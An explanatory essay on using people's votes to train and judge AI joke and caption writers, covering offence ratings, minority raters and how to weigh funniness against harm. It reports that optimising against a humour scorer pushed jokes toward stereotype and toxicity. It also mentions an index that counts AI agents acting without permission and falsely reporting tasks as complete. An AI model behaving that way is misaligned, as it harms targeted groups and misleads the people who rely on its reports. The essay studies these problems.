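Suppose a joke mocks a group that makes up 10% of the voters. Everyone in that group votes against it, but 60% of the other voters prefer it to a harmless rival, so it wins with 54% of the vote. Collecting more votes would only confirm the result. The voters disagree because the joke targets some of them, not only because their tastes differ.

An automatic humour score can have the same fault. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (2025) had models complete the same joke in five ways and kept the version that a humour scorer rated highest. Average scores rose by up to 7% as the jokes became more stereotyped, and by about 6% as they became more toxic. Where a scorer was trained on Reddit users' preferences, the paper suggests that those preferences may explain part of the increase. The increases are modest, but best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning would repeatedly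 favour the higher-scoring jokes.

*The New Yorker*'s staff remove offensive captions before the caption contest goes to a vote, so the ratings don't show how voters would treat them. A reward model trained on the contest therefore has no examples of offensive captions with low ratings, and may well give one a high score. A developer who uses that reward model to train a caption writer also has to filter out offensive captions, as the magazine's staff do.

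For HaHackathon, the 2021 shared task, Meaney and colleagues collected ratings of both funniness and offence, so a researcher can look for jokes that score highly on both. The raters varied in age, gender, political views and income, according to the University of Edinburgh's *HaHackathon Semeval2021*.

Average ratings can still hide the people a joke hurts. If 18 raters give a joke 0 for offence and two give it 5, its average is 0.5. A random panel of 20 also has a 36% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. To find out whether a joke hurts a particular group, researchers need to recruit enough of its members and report their ratings separately.

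A developer who has both ratings must also decide how to combine them. One way is to subtract the offence score, multiplied by some weight, from the funniness score. With a weight of 0.4, a joke with 4.5 for funniness and 3 for offence gets 3.3, and beats a harmless joke with 3 for funniness. A weight of 1 reverses the order. Another way is to set a fixed limit on offence and reject any joke that exceeds it, however funny it is. The developer can't work out which rule to use from people's votes on the jokes.

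### What more votes say about alignment

If a newly trained model wins more votes than the old one in a fair test, it has become better at giving those voters what they like, which is most of a caption writer's job. Alignment in the wider sense also includes honesty, avoiding harm and respect for minorities. A model may win more votes without improving in these areas, or even by getting worse in them.

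Caption contests barely test honesty. Readers don't expect a caption to be true, so a model could win every week and still invent the side effects of a medicine. Honesty matters in chat, but voters can only penalize the falsehoods they notice. Votes can also miss harm, because it often falls on people who aren't voting or affects the voter only later. And a majority vote can't protect the minority.

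In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index that measures some of these things separately. It uses records of AI agents at work to count failures such as acting without permission and deceptively reporting a task as complete. A model could do well on the creative-writing board and badly on the index.

Developers may still need people's preferences. The usual alternative for open-ended work is a rubric, and Baldo and colleagues argue that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Preferences can capture qualities that people recognise but can't describe. The caption studies support this, since Zhou and colleagues improved their judge far more by training it on the crowd's choices than by telling it what sort of person to be. They also suggest that artificial general intelligence may require collecting preferences systematically across creative fields. Their results,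 from one magazine's readers and one kind of joke, don't show that, but it is hard to see how a model could learn what those readers find funny without some record of what they have liked.

The record should keep individual votes as well as averages, because averages alone would hide differences in taste from the developer. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements of each item and found that reward models and model judges matched people's ratings less well where individual tastes differed.

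Developers also need new votes as the model changes. The people whose preferences trained Baldo and colleagues' reward model had compared ordinary stories, and probably none of them had judged many stories in a row about something galactic.
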